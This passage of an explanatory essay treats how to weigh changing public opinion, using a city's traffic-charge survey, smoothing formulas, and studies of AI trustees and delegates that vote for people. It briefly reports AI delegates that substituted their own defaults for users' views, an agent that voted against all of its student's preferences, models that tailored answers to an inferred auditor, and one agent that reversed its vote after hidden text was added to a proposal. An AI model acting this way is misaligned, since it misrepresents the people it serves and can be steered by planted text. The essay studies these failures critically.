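| Average, λ = 0.3 | 54.0 | 53.1 | 54.0 | 50.7 | 49.0 | 50.2 | 51.6 | 51.7 |
| Average, λ = 0.2 | 54.0 | 53.4 | 53.9 | 51.7 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 |

With λ = 0.3, the city suspends the charge in month 5 and restores it in month 6. With λ = 0.2, it never suspends the charge.

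If support had stayed at 43 per cent from month 4 onwards, the city would have suspended the charge in month 5 with λ = 0.2. With λ = 0.1 it would have waited until month 8, after four months in which most residents opposed the charge. The choice of λ can therefore change policy, sometimes by a small margin. With λ = 0.2, the average in month 5 would have been 49.99. If the first survey had found 55 per cent support instead of 54, the charge would have lasted another month.

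### What each rule costs

To compare the rules, the city has to say what it wants to avoid. Suppose that each change of policy counts as 4 units of loss, for new signs, refunds and rewritten delivery contracts, and that each month in which the policy goes against that month's majority counts as 1. The table gives each rule's total for the real series, in which the fall was temporary, and for the imagined series, in which the fall lasted. It also includes two simpler rules, under which the city changes policy only after two or three surveys in a row show a majority for the change.

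| Rule | Temporary dip | Cost | Lasting fall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | Suspends in month 4, restores in 6 | 8 | Suspends in month 4 | 4 |
| Smooth, λ = 0.3 | Suspends in month 5, restores in 6 | 9 | Suspends in month 5 | 5 |
| Smooth, λ = 0.2 | Never suspends | 2 | Suspends in month 5 | 5 |
| Smooth, λ = 0.1 | Never suspends | 2 | Suspends in month 8 | 8 |
| Two surveys in a row | Suspends in month 5, restores in 7 | 10 | Suspends in month 5 | 5 |
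| Three surveys in a row | Never suspends | 2 | Suspends in month 6 | 6 |

A little smoothing can be worse than none. If the city uses λ = 0.3, or waits for two surveys in a row, it reacts to the dip late and then has to reverse itself, so it loses from both the delay and the changes.

The λ = 0.2 rule does well here partly by luck. If support had stayed at 45 per cent for one more month before recovering to 53, a city using this rule would have suspended the charge in month 6 and restored it in month 7, at a cost of 10. Deferring would still have cost 8. The rule of three surveys in a row costs slightly more than λ = 0.2 in the lasting fall. However, residents can check it without a calculator, and nobody has to choose a starting value.

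Which rule is better also depends on the probability π that the fall will last. If a change of policy costs 4 units, the expected cost is 8(1 − π) + 4π for deferring and 2(1 − π) + 5π for smoothing with λ = 0.2. These are equal when π is 6/7, so the city should defer only if it is at least 86 per cent sure that the fall will last. The threshold would be 67 per cent if a change cost 2 units. If it cost 1 unit, deferring would never have the higher expected cost.

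Whoever sets the penalties therefore makes much of the decision. A penalty of 1 for each month against the majority assumes that the 43 per cent expresses a wish and that the city wrongs people by ignoring it. An official who thinks residents are only frightened might set this penalty near zero, and a parent on a dangerous side street might set it at 20. The city should publish its penalties, because residents can argue about how bad a month's delay is much more easily than about λ.

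### How much smoothing survey error justifies

Survey error is a reason to smooth even if changing policy costs nothing. How much smoothing it justifies depends on how fast opinion really moves. Koopman (2016), in *Local Level Model*, a set of lecture slides, works through the standard model:

*x*ₜ = μₜ + εₜ  and  μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + ηₜ

True support, μ, takes a random step η each month, and the survey records it with a random error ε. Call the variance of the steps *q* and the variance of the survey error *r*. (A variance is the square of the typical size.) If *p* is the variance of the city's uncertainty about true support just before a new survey, the best weight to give that survey is

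λ = *p* / (*p* + *r*)

An uncertain city should lean on the new survey, and a city with a noisy survey should lean on what it already believed. The survey reduces the city's uncertainty to λ*r*, and another month of drift adds *q*, so before the next survey *p* = λ*r* + *q*. After enough months λ settles at a constant value. Putting the second equation into the first, and writing *s* for *q*/*r*, gives λ² + *s*λ − *s* = 0, so

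λ = (−*s* + √(*s*² + 4*s*)) / 2

The result comes from the economist John Muth. According to QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, Milton Friedman assumed in 1956 that people forecast their income by exponential smoothing, mainly because this seemed plausible. In 1960 Muth worked out how income would have to behave for that to be the best linear forecast, and arrived at this model. QuantEcon's example has a typical step of 1 and a typical error of 5, so *s* is 0.04, and both its program and the formula give a weight of 0.181.

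For the city's 1,000 respondents, *r* is about 2.5, the square of the 1.6-point standard error. If true support typically drifts by one point a month, *q* is 1, *s* is 0.4 and the best weight is about 0.46. The running average will then typically be off by 1.1 points, compared with 1.6 for the latest survey alone. With λ = 0.2 the typical error rises to 1.4 points, because the average lags behind real changes. With λ = 0.1 it rises to 2.1 points, which is worse than using only the latest survey.

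For 0.2 to be the best weight, opinion would have to drift by only about 0.35 points a month, and for 0.1, by about 0.17. A designer who smooths more heavily than the formula indicates needs a reason besides survey error, such as the cost of changing policy.

The best estimate of opinion doesn't necessarily lead to the policy with the lowest cost, either. With λ = 0.46, the city would suspend the charge in month 4 and restore it in month 7, at a cost of 9. It would do better to estimate support with the weight that survey error justifies, then apply a separate, published rule for how large or lasting a majority has to be before policy changes. If it uses a single λ for both, nobody can tell how much of the delay comes from correcting for survey error and how much from a preference for keeping the existing policy.

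### Finding the two variances

The value of 2.5 for *r* accounts only for random sampling error. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, discusses the study of 4,221 late-campaign polls, whose actual margins of error were about twice the usual ones. If the city's typical error were also twice as large, *r* would be 10 and the best weight would fall to 0.27. But the statistician Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the study, agrees in the comments that the factor of two is a convenient summary of those polls but a poor general rule.

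Part of that extra error shouldn't count towards *r*. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* found that polls for the same election were off in the same direction by about 2 points on average, perhaps because pollsters all struggle to reach the same groups. Averaging cannot remove an error that every survey contains. If the city's survey always misses people without a phone, smoothing over ten years will make the estimate steadier but won't correct it.

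The city can also estimate both variances from its own record. A random error that makes one survey too high also makes the next change look too negative, so survey error causes successive changes to reverse each other, which real drift doesn't do. In Koopman's model, the covariance between one month's change and the next is −*r*, and the variance of the changes is *q* + 2*r*. The changes in the city's series are −3, 5, −13, 2, 8, 2 and −3. They give a rough *r* of 11, a *q* of 18 and a best weight of 0.69, which would mean hardly smoothing at all. But this result depends almost entirely on the fall in month 4, and eight surveys are far too few. The method becomes useful with several years of surveys. In *Tracking opinion over time*, Green, Gerber and De Boef (1999) recommend the Kalman filter, the general procedure behind these equations, for separating sampling error from true change. It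 greatly reduced the error in their examples on party identification.

### Sudden jumps

The formula assumes that opinion moves in many small steps whose sizes follow a normal distribution. With a typical step of one point, about 95 per cent of monthly steps are smaller than two points. A 13-point fall between two surveys should then practically never happen, even after allowing for the error in both. If it does, the model probably doesn't fit that month, and the weight it gives is no longer the best one. A weight of 0.46 is much too high if a garbled question caused the fall, but too low if the fall is real, because more than half of the gap between the average and true support would remain after the first month.

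*Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (Tierney and Volfovsky, 2022) shows what happens when analysts assume the wrong kind of movement by comparing three models of American election polls: preferences stay fixed, move in a straight line, or take random steps like those in the formula. In the third model, a poll taken *t* days before the election has an effective variance of τ² + *t*γ², where τ² is the poll's own error and γ² is the variance of a day's movement. Polls therefore lose weight faster with age when opinion moves more from day to day.

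In Pennsylvania in 2008, support rose and fell considerably in the last 100 days before the election. As Tierney and Volfovsky added earlier polls, the polls appeared to have overstated Republican support under the fixed model and understated it under the straight-line model. Both models treated real movement as polling error. Across presidential elections, the straight-line model's margin for unexplained error in large polls was two to three times as wide as the random-step model's. An analyst who assumes that public opinion barely moves will mistake real changes for large survey errors, and will then have an apparently scientific reason to smooth those changes away.

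The random-step model worked for these campaigns because it had data from many polls taken close together. A city with one survey a month has less data. When a change is far outside the range that the model allows, the city should stop averaging and look for the cause.

### Supermajorities and cooling-off periods

If true support is steady at 52 per cent, about one survey in ten will come out below 50 by chance, so a city that defers will suspend a popular charge about once a year. Three such surveys in a row will happen by chance only about once in a thousand tries. Waiting for three in a row therefore protects against chance results, but it also delays the response to real changes, most of all when opinion is close. If true support falls to 49 per cent, the city will need nearly six surveys on average before it sees three majorities in a row against the charge. That delay may be acceptable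 because the majority against the charge is small, but it always favours whichever policy is already in place.

A supermajority rule favours the existing policy more strongly. Suppose the city changes policy only when 60 per cent want the change. The 57 per cent who oppose the charge in month 4 are too few, so the charge survives the dip at a cost of 2. In the lasting fall, the cost is 5 by month 8, the same as with λ = 0.2, but it then rises by 1 every month indefinitely because a stable majority of 57 per cent can never change the policy. A lower threshold doesn't necessarily help. If 55 per cent were enough, the city would suspend the charge in month 4 and restore it only in month 7, because the 53 per cent support in month 6 would be too little. The total cost would be 9.

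Supermajority rules are a poor way to handle volatile preferences because they test only the size of a majority, and a passing alarm can produce a very large one. A delay rule tests whether the majority lasts. The better argument for requiring a supermajority is that the policy protects something a majority shouldn't be able to take away easily, such as the breathing of residents with severe asthma. The city would have to defend that as an argument about residents' interests.

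Under a *cooling-off period*, the city announces a change but carries it out only if a second survey confirms it. With a two-month wait, the city would announce the suspension in month 4. In month 6, it would cancel the suspension in the real series, or carry it out if the fall had lasted. The costs are 2 and 6, as with three surveys in a row. The advantage over an average that slips slowly towards 50 is that everyone knows in month 4 what is at stake. Opponents and supporters can make their case, and the city can use the two months to test the question's wording or ask residents why they changed their answers.

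### Decisions that cannot be reversed

The city can suspend the charge and bring it back later, but it may never be able to if it tears out the cameras and sells them. OECD's *Quasi-option value* sets out economists' argument for caution in such cases, as applied to environmental policy. Waiting has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible, its consequences are uncertain and the uncertainty will shrink with time, because the decision-maker can act on what they learn.

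Suppose that removing the cameras in month 4 saves 6 units, but there is an even chance that support will recover, in which case the city will have lost a charge that residents want, at a cost of 10. The expected gain from removing them now is 6 − 5 = 1, so removal passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the city waits two months, it will know whether support has recovered, and it can remove the cameras only if support has not. Removal would then save 5, because the two months of maintenance cost 1. The expected gain from waiting is half of 5, or 2.5. The difference of 1.5 between waiting and removing the cameras now, the better of the two immediate choices, is the *quasi-option value*.

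All of this value comes from what the city learns while it waits. If two more surveys would leave it as unsure as before, waiting would only waste a unit. Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they could never recover, but allow warming they can't reverse. If the accident showed that drivers avoiding the charge are speeding past a school, another child may be hurt while the city waits for more surveys.

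Evidence on the size of the effect is thin. A study of Costa Rican forests, which the OECD cites, found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world. People do seem to dislike committing early. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation they implicitly wanted for giving up another year to learn was more than three-quarters of their average willingness to pay. An AI system should demand more evidence of a lasting majority for steps it can't undo than for steps it can, because a single threshold will be too low for the first kind or too high for the second.

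### Giving some sources less weight

Discounting can mean giving less weight to less informative surveys, without judging anyone's reasons. The simplest version weights each survey by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (Jackman, 2005) gives an example in which one firm finds 53 per cent support among 1,400 people and another finds 50 per cent among 2,500. The precision-weighted average is 51.1 per cent, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, which is smaller than that of either poll.

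This works only if neither firm is biased. Jackman collected 66 polls by five organisations from the months before Australia's 2004 election. Their estimates of support for the governing Coalition ranged from 42 to 54 per cent, a wider range than that of the results in the 22 elections from 1949 to 2001. Differences between organisations accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation. After allowing for movement over time, Jackman estimated that an online poll had understated the Coalition's support by 5.7 points on average, and a mostly face-to-face poll by 4.9. With each organisation's bias removed, Jackman's estimate of support moved by about 2 points over the campaign, although someone following the headlines would have seen a volatile public.

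Correcting for a source's bias is one of the easiest discounts to defend, because the analyst applies the same correction whichever side it helps. But Jackman could estimate the biases only because the election revealed the true figure. Without that figure, he points out, an analyst can't use the model to distinguish a biased set of polls from a different level of support. The city has no election to reveal true support for its charge. If two firms run its survey, it can measure the difference between them and avoid mistaking a change of firm for a change of opinion, but it can't learn from their answers which firm is right. It could compare each firm's respondents with known facts about residents, such as the share who own a car.

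### Weighting recent answers in training

Developers face the same choice when they train a language model on people's judgements collected over several years. Many use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts a model so that it favours the replies people preferred in pairs. Ordinary DPO treats a judgement from three years ago like one from yesterday. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply each judgement's contribution to the training by

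γ^(*T* − *t* − 1)

where *T* is the present, *t* is when the person made the judgement and γ is between 0 and 1. This is exponential smoothing again, with γ in the place of 1 − λ. At γ = 0.95, the value in several of their experiments, the latest 10 of 100 time steps carry about 40 per cent of the total weight.

For a simplified class of models, they also derive a value for γ:

γ = 1 − √(*B* / (*dT*))

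Here *B* is an upper limit on the total drift in preferences, and *d* is the number of features the model uses. With *d* = 8 and *T* = 100, a drift limit of 2 gives a γ of 0.95, and a limit of 8 gives 0.90. As with *q* in the survey formula, older data lose weight more quickly when preferences change faster.

In one test, Son and colleagues blended survey answers from different countries so that opinion moved gradually from American answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. A model trained with their method ranked more than 60 per cent of new pairs correctly by the final country's answers, compared with about 55 per cent for ordinary methods. In tests with a sudden switch, the advantage reached 20 per cent when the switch came late and affected most of the answers. When preferences didn't change, the method did as well as ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt without changing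 the weights hardly helped.

All the drift in these experiments was artificial, and the researchers scored every model by the newest preferences. The results therefore show that recency weighting finds the newest preferences, which is useful if those are the right ones. If the last ten time steps had been a passing scare, the same weighting would have given 40 per cent of the influence to the scare. In some of the tests, Son and colleagues also set γ using the date of the switch, which a developer would rarely know. As Keswani and colleagues argue, reweighting suits people who have really changed their minds, while training methods that tolerate random errors suit people who answer erratically. For people who are still working out what they think, Keswani and colleagues point to systems that model the learning and aim for the view those people eventually reach.

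A system that learns from feedback can also smooth by accident. *PREFER* (2026) tested a program that summarises reviews for a user and adapts to their feedback. When the researchers shifted a simulated user's interest from one aspect of a product to another, both versions of the program were slow to adjust, but the version that chose its material partly at random recovered better. A program that shows people only what they used to like gets little evidence that they now like something else. The city's system would have the same problem if it stopped asking about options that were once unpopular.

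An agent that serves one person should at least store a date with every preference. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test for AI assistants, tracks when a simulated user last expressed each preference over six months of conversations, and includes the outdated preference as a wrong answer. The test can therefore distinguish an assistant that never saw a preference from one that looked it up wrongly or failed to update it. Only the failure to update is a fault in how the assistant weighs old and new preferences.

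### When the policy changes what people want

Smoothing treats opinion as if it changes independently of the city's decisions. *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* (2023), a survey of research on repeated group decisions, separates preferences that change for outside reasons from "adaptive" ones that change because of earlier decisions. (The word has a different meaning in Elster's fable of the fox.) Preferring a meatless meal on Fridays is an example of the first kind, and not wanting to eat at the same restaurant twice in a row is an example of the second.

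Neither deferring nor smoothing works well with the second kind. Suppose 55 per cent of residents want the charge suspended whenever they are paying it, and 55 per cent want it back whenever they are stuck in traffic without it. Deferring would make the city change policy every month, while averaging the answers would give a result so close to 50 per cent that luck would decide the policy. The city would do better to ask about a lower charge, since the alternating answers suggest that residents dislike both extremes.

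A planner who can predict how a policy will change people might take those changes into account. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, use a Markov decision process, as Carroll and colleagues did, but their state is the preferences of a whole group. Each month's reward depends on the sum of everyone's satisfaction at that time, and the planner chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward, giving later months slightly less weight. Kulkarni and Neth show that this reward follows from standard conditions in social choice theory, including that the reward must favour an option everyone prefers.

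The resulting policy can nevertheless choose an option that everybody currently opposes. Suppose every resident now rates suspending the charge at 5 and keeping it at 3. If the city keeps it, they will come to like the quieter streets and rate it at 8 next month. If the city suspends it, they will still rate suspension at 5. If next month counts for 90 per cent as much as this one, keeping the charge scores 3 + 0.9 × 8 = 10.2 and suspending it scores 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. Kulkarni and Neth accept this consequence. They quote the computer scientists David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia, who hold instead that if all the members of a group prefer one choice to another at any point, the group should not make the less preferred choice.

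The disagreement is about whether approval that a policy will create counts in favour of that policy. Kulkarni and Neth's planner counts it and so chooses the quieter streets, but the same calculation would favour turning Bob into a contented conspiracy theorist. The model also assumes the planner knows in advance how each policy will change people, but no city knows that residents will move from 3 to 8. Parkes and Procaccia's condition is safer, though it protects people less than it seems to. It applies only when residents are unanimous, which a thousand people almost never are, so a planner that respected it could still override 99 per cent of them. A city that keeps an unpopular charge because it expects residents to come to approve of it is acting as a trustee. It should say so and set a date by which residents can judge whether they have.

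### Matching the rule to the cause

No single rule suits every reason for a change in the figures. This table matches the main causes to the response that fits each of them:

| Cause | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | The change is within the margin and soon reverses | Smooth, with the weight that the error justifies |
| Different people answered | The mix of drivers and other groups has changed | Reweight the sample, then defer |
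| New wording or survey firm | Random halves answer the two versions differently | Subtract the difference, then defer |
| Mixed feelings | The same people go back and forth with no trend | Smooth over many months |
| Passing alarm | Support falls after a news story and recovers as coverage fades | Wait for a short, fixed period, then defer |
| New facts | Residents mention a fact about the charge, and it is true | Defer at once |
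| A change in the charge itself | Answers about the ideal charge stay the same | Defer, and start a new average |
| New values or circumstances | The same people keep giving the new answer | Defer, and drop the old answers |
| The city's own AI | A random group that never used it answers differently | Discount the shift, unless accurate information caused it |

In month 4 the city can check several of these explanations within days. It knows whether it changed the question, the survey firm or the price, and it can compare this month's respondents with last month's. A fall of 13 points is unlikely to be chance. The remaining explanations are a passing alarm, new facts and a lasting change of mind. Any of them can produce the same 43 per cent, and the city needs more time to tell a passing alarm from a lasting change of mind.

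The city can investigate the facts straight away. If the accident report shows that the charge is sending fast traffic down side streets, the city should act on the danger immediately, whatever the results of the next survey. If not, it could announce in month 4 that it will suspend the charge in month 6 unless support recovers. Compared with deferring, the loss is 2 units larger if the fall in support lasts and 6 units smaller if it doesn't. The city has to fix the date in advance, because otherwise it could keep extending the wait until it gets the answer it wants.

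## Letting an AI judge long-term interests

A city that keeps an unpopular charge for residents' own good has to judge what is good for them. An AI system could make that judgement for each resident and vote accordingly on their behalf, acting as a trustee in Burke's sense. Fulay and colleagues tested how the same language models vote as trustees and as delegates.

### One hundred synthetic voters

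GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, invented 100 Americans and wrote a biography of each. One is Carlos Ramirez, a 29-year-old Democrat from San Diego who is a manager at a technology firm and volunteers at his church. The group has 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents.

The models voted on behalf of these people on fifteen policies. Ten are contested, such as raising the minimum wage, regulating abortion more strictly and providing universal healthcare. Fulay and colleagues judged that experts largely agree on the other five. Experts support free trade, vaccination, fluoride in water and cutting carbon emissions, and they consider genetically modified food safe. Every policy had an opposite version. For example, the models voted both on increasing immigration and on limiting or reducing it.

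The experiment used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. Each model first judged whether the policy would benefit society, without reading a biography. This was its *default* vote. As a delegate, it read a biography and predicted how that person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good each outcome would be for the person in the short term and in the long term.

### From scores to a vote

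A formula then combines the two scores for each outcome:

U = α × short + (1 − α) × long

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the short term. The trustee votes yes if U is higher for yes than for no.

Suppose a model considers whether to keep the traffic charge on behalf of a resident with asthma. It scores keeping the charge at 40 in the short term, because of the cost, and 80 in the long term. It scores suspending the charge at 60 and 50. Then

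U(keep) = 40α + 80(1 − α) = 80 − 40α

U(suspend) = 60α + 50(1 − α) = 50 + 10α

The trustee votes to keep the charge only if α is below 0.6. If the model's guess for the long-term benefit had been 70 instead of 80, α would have to be below 0.5. The resident has supplied neither α nor the scores.

In another version, the model scores six successive five-year periods, and the total is

U = Σₜ αᵗuₜ, for *t* from 0 to 5

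In this formula, a higher α gives *more* weight to the future. The first five years get a sixth of the total weight when α = 1 and about half when α = 0.5.

Sometimes the choice of α makes no difference. Margaret, one of the invented voters, is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it scored yes at 85 and 90, and no at 50 and 40, so yes wins whatever α is. Her vote changed because the trustee scores were based on what would benefit her instead of what she would choose. The time horizon did matter for Maria, a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. Claude scored having universal healthcare at 55 and 70 for her, and not having it at 75 and 50, so her trustee votes yes only if α is below 0.5.

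Margaret might agree that the pension would help her and still believe that the government shouldn't provide it. A trustee that scores only the benefits to her has no good way to count that belief. Burke at least expected a trustee to consider the whole nation.

### Where the votes moved

This table shows how often votes on contested policies matched the model's default. The trustee figures are for a trustee that gives most weight to the long term.

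| Votes | Delegate (per cent) | Trustee (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57 | 72 |
| Claude Haiku | 65 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 73 |
| Republican profiles, all models | 19 | 62 |
| Independent profiles, all models | 78 | 81 |
| Democratic profiles, all models | 92 | 86 |
| Profiles earning under $50,000, all models | 54 | 76 |
| Profiles earning over $100,000, all models | 73 | 78 |

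The defaults on these policies were mostly liberal. On the five policies with an expert consensus, trustee votes generally moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. GPT-4o mini's votes, however, moved slightly away from the experts' view on average.

Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off between better-informed votes and more biased ones. But their experiment can't separate the two effects, because the models' default positions on the consensus policies almost always agreed with the experts. A trustee that voted for its default position every time would have looked well informed on those policies and biased on the others. A better test would include policies on which the default position conflicts with expert opinion.

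Support for more immigration rose from 59 per cent among delegates to 92 per cent among trustees, averaged over the four models. Some of that rise may come from a tendency to vote yes. When the models voted instead on limiting or reducing immigration, opposition to doing so rose from about 70 to 88 per cent, an increase just over half as large. GPT-4o mini as a trustee voted to raise tariffs in 97 per cent of cases and to keep them low in every case. The percentages in the table cover both versions of each policy, so this tendency should distort them less.

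The gap between Republican and Democratic profiles shrank from 73 points to 24, so a parliament of these trustees would be far less divided than the voters it represented. Poorer Republicans may stand to gain from public pensions and healthcare, or the models may have replaced these voters' politics with their own. The results fit both explanations because the models made up the scores.

A shared bias is especially harmful when a city adds up votes. If the same model votes for every resident, its bias pushes all the votes in the same direction, so representing more residents doesn't cancel out the bias.

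### Newer models and real voters

No real voters took part, so nobody could ask Margaret whether she preferred the delegate or the trustee. Even the delegate votes may not resemble those of real Americans. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports that AI agents playing members of the public do not reliably reproduce the pattern of opinion in the population they are supposed to represent.

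Newer models have also replaced the four in the experiment, which Fulay and colleagues published in conference proceedings in March 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated it with current ones. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) does provide some evidence about newer models' defaults, from 7,434 people who rated AI answers to political questions. Liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok, although the lean varied by issue. A trustee built on one of these models could therefore still drift in a liberal direction, but the study didn't ask models to vote on anyone's behalf.

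A model's default may also depend on its guess about who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), researchers gave models political questions with no information about the person asking, and asked them which answer that person wanted. On average, the models named the answer associated with Democrats 75 per cent of the time and the one associated with Republicans 11 per cent. If models adjust their answers to such guesses, a trustee might vote differently when a city's transport department runs it than when a researcher tests it.

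### Agents that deliberate for absent users

A system can act as a trustee without anyone intending it to. Agents on Habermolt are supposed to express their users' views, but they often write about subjects their users have never discussed with them. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, using a score that is 1 for texts with the same meaning. The score averaged 0.745 when agents wrote opinions from memory and 0.649 when they first interviewed their users on the topic. The agents probably filled gaps in their knowledge with opinions the language model would produce for any user.

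Agents that users ran on their own software averaged 0.747, so the result probably isn't due to one particular model's habits. More information about the user didn't help either. Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were slightly more like everyone else's, with a correlation of 0.15. The interview figure comes from only 33 opinions, though, and people who agree to an interview may already have more distinctive views. An agent could also make up an unusual opinion, so variety doesn't show accuracy. Still, if the city wants agents to speak for residents about the traffic charge, it should have them ask residents about the charge itself.

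Habermolt users can edit whatever their agents write, so their latest views take priority, at least in principle. The system also emails each user weekly about the recent action that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. In a small sample of 48 actions by 13 users, most corrections updated the agent's memory.

Updating an agent's memory affects only what the agent does next. Suppose a resident turns against the charge in month 4 and tells their agent. The agent will oppose the charge in new deliberations, but it will still count as a supporter in the old ones until the resident finds and edits each contribution. The more active the agent has been, the more work this takes. Low and colleagues suggest dividing the memory into separate pieces and recording which contributions each piece influenced. They also point out that deliberation is supposed to change people's minds,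 which it can hardly do if they don't take part.

People seem fairly satisfied with being represented in this way. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans help divide budgets between AI safety priorities by three methods. Participants personally joined a discussion with AI agents (which they rated 7.6 out of 10), sent an agent to speak for them (6.9), or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone (6.1). Sending an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap between the single AI and taking part personally on a separate satisfaction questionnaire, but only a little over half of the gap on the ratings out of 10.

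Participants generally thought the agents had argued for what they wanted, but their satisfaction doesn't establish that the agents did. People's own preferred budgets also changed, by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part themselves and 13.9 when an agent took part for them. There was no comparison group that simply answered twice, so it is unclear how much of this change was normal variation in people's answers.

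Some agents also had more influence than others. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. Agents did better when they spoke later or were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. Those running on Claude Opus 5 also did better, while those running on Mistral Large did worst. Giving every resident one agent therefore wouldn't give them an equal say if some had a better model or knew which instructions worked.

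### Classroom trials of voting agents

Thirty Stanford undergraduates voted on ten real shareholder proposals and later taught personal AI agents to vote for them. *Training AI to Govern for Us* reports that the agents matched their students' votes 62 per cent of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

Two agents got all ten votes right. One student had told her agent to ask the questions it expected to be hardest for her, and another had told his agent to challenge his answers. These methods are promising, but the evidence is weak. If every agent had a 62 per cent chance of getting each vote right, about 3 per cent of such classes would still have two or more perfect scores. The students also cast each vote only once, so some mismatches may have been votes the students themselves wouldn't have repeated.

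The agents then met in a simulated legislature, where they could pay one another for votes on three proposals while the students watched. One agent sold its vote on the issue its student cared about least and used the proceeds to buy votes on issues he cared about more. The student approved. Another voted against all of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. Many agents paid for votes that were already going their way. Most of them had learned what their students wanted but not how strongly, and an agent needs both to compromise sensibly.

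Changes to a proposal's wording can mislead agents too. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, a political scientist describes an agent that voted as its owner would have on a difficult proposal about Microsoft, but reversed its vote after its owner added hidden text falsely claiming support from major investors. A second agent followed the principles of ISS, a firm that advises shareholders how to vote, and agreed with ISS on more than 90 per cent of 35 proposals. Small changes to the agent's instructions noticeably altered that figure. If many voters relied on a few such models, people could draft proposals to suit the models instead of the voters.

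### AI in shareholder voting

Shareholder voting is already moving in this direction. Asset managers vote on behalf of their funds' investors, and often follow the advice of ISS or its main competitor, Glass Lewis. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management arm, which has more than $7 trillion in client assets, said it would stop using such firms for votes at American companies. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*, an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ would analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers.

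People reportedly still make the decisions, with advice from the AI. In a memo quoted by Banking Dive, JPMorgan promised to vote "solely in clients' best interests". This is a trustee's promise, which the bank can keep without asking clients what they want. Fortune (2026) warned that JPMorgan may have replaced the old gatekeepers with itself.

The day after JPMorgan's announcement, Brian Daly of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American investment advisers, spoke about such systems. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that Daly welcomed AI that helps advisers with votes, but said that systems able to carry out their own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgement. Daly also wanted advisers to oversee these systems and make them transparent, consistent and auditable, according to ESG Dive.

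Investors can also have more direct control. The asset manager Vanguard lets them choose among several voting policies, and Vanguard (2026) reports that more than half a million now do so. But each policy covers many issues at once, so an investor who supports climate proposals except in their own industry may not find one that fits. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor an AI representative that learns their particular views. If investor *i* owns a share *v*ᵢ of the fund and would support a proposal with probability *p*ᵢ, the fund's estimated support is

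Σᵢ *v*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

Suppose three investors own 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a fund, and their representatives estimate the probabilities that they would vote yes at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Weighted by ownership, estimated support is 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 61 per cent. If each representative has to vote yes or no instead, only the first votes yes, and support is 50 per cent. The proposal allows either method, so the designer's choice could decide a close vote. Shareholders' votes depend on how much they own, so even a successful trial would not show how to protect an equal say among citizens.

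### The case for trustees and the case for delegates

The main arguments for AI trustees are that people lack the time and the knowledge to judge every decision. Fulay, Demir and colleagues expect AI representatives to predict first how investors would vote, and later how they would vote with much more time and knowledge. They take the idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed in 2004 that AI should follow the choices people would make if they were better informed and more rational. The simulation paper adds that a representative that always agrees with people may flatter them at the expense of their long-term interests.

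In *One Person, One Bot* (2025), the philosopher Liat Lavi defends AI delegates. She imagines giving every citizen an agent that votes on each proposed law according to its owner's views. César Hidalgo, who has worked on a similar idea with Jairo Gudiño, calls it augmented democracy. Citizens could decide how much freedom to allow their agents, or step in to vote themselves. Some people object to AI taking a larger role. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position or tries to influence its users, and some wanted it to "leave the decision to the human".

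Lavi acknowledges several dangers. A public that votes on everything may be easy to manipulate, so Lavi wants constitutional protections that are hard to change. A digital system could also expose how people vote. Lavi's most pressing worry is that the system would take power from the leaders who would have to set it up.

Lack of time was a good reason for Bristol's voters to trust Burke, but it isn't a good reason to prefer an AI trustee to an AI delegate, because Lavi's delegates would also read every proposal. The argument from knowledge is stronger, but it covers only part of a trustee's job. An AI may predict better than a resident how the traffic charge will affect the air on their street. It has no similar advantage in deciding how much cleaner air is worth to that resident, or how much the next year should count against the next thirty. A city could therefore let the AI make the forecasts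 and ask residents to set the weights, including α.

Delegates also have a weakness, because they are accountable only if people check what they do. On Habermolt, few users revised an opinion. In the solar-power study, *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, participants sometimes endorsed their agent's views as their own though the agent had expressed them quite differently. The researchers worry that helping to design an agent may lead people to trust it too much.

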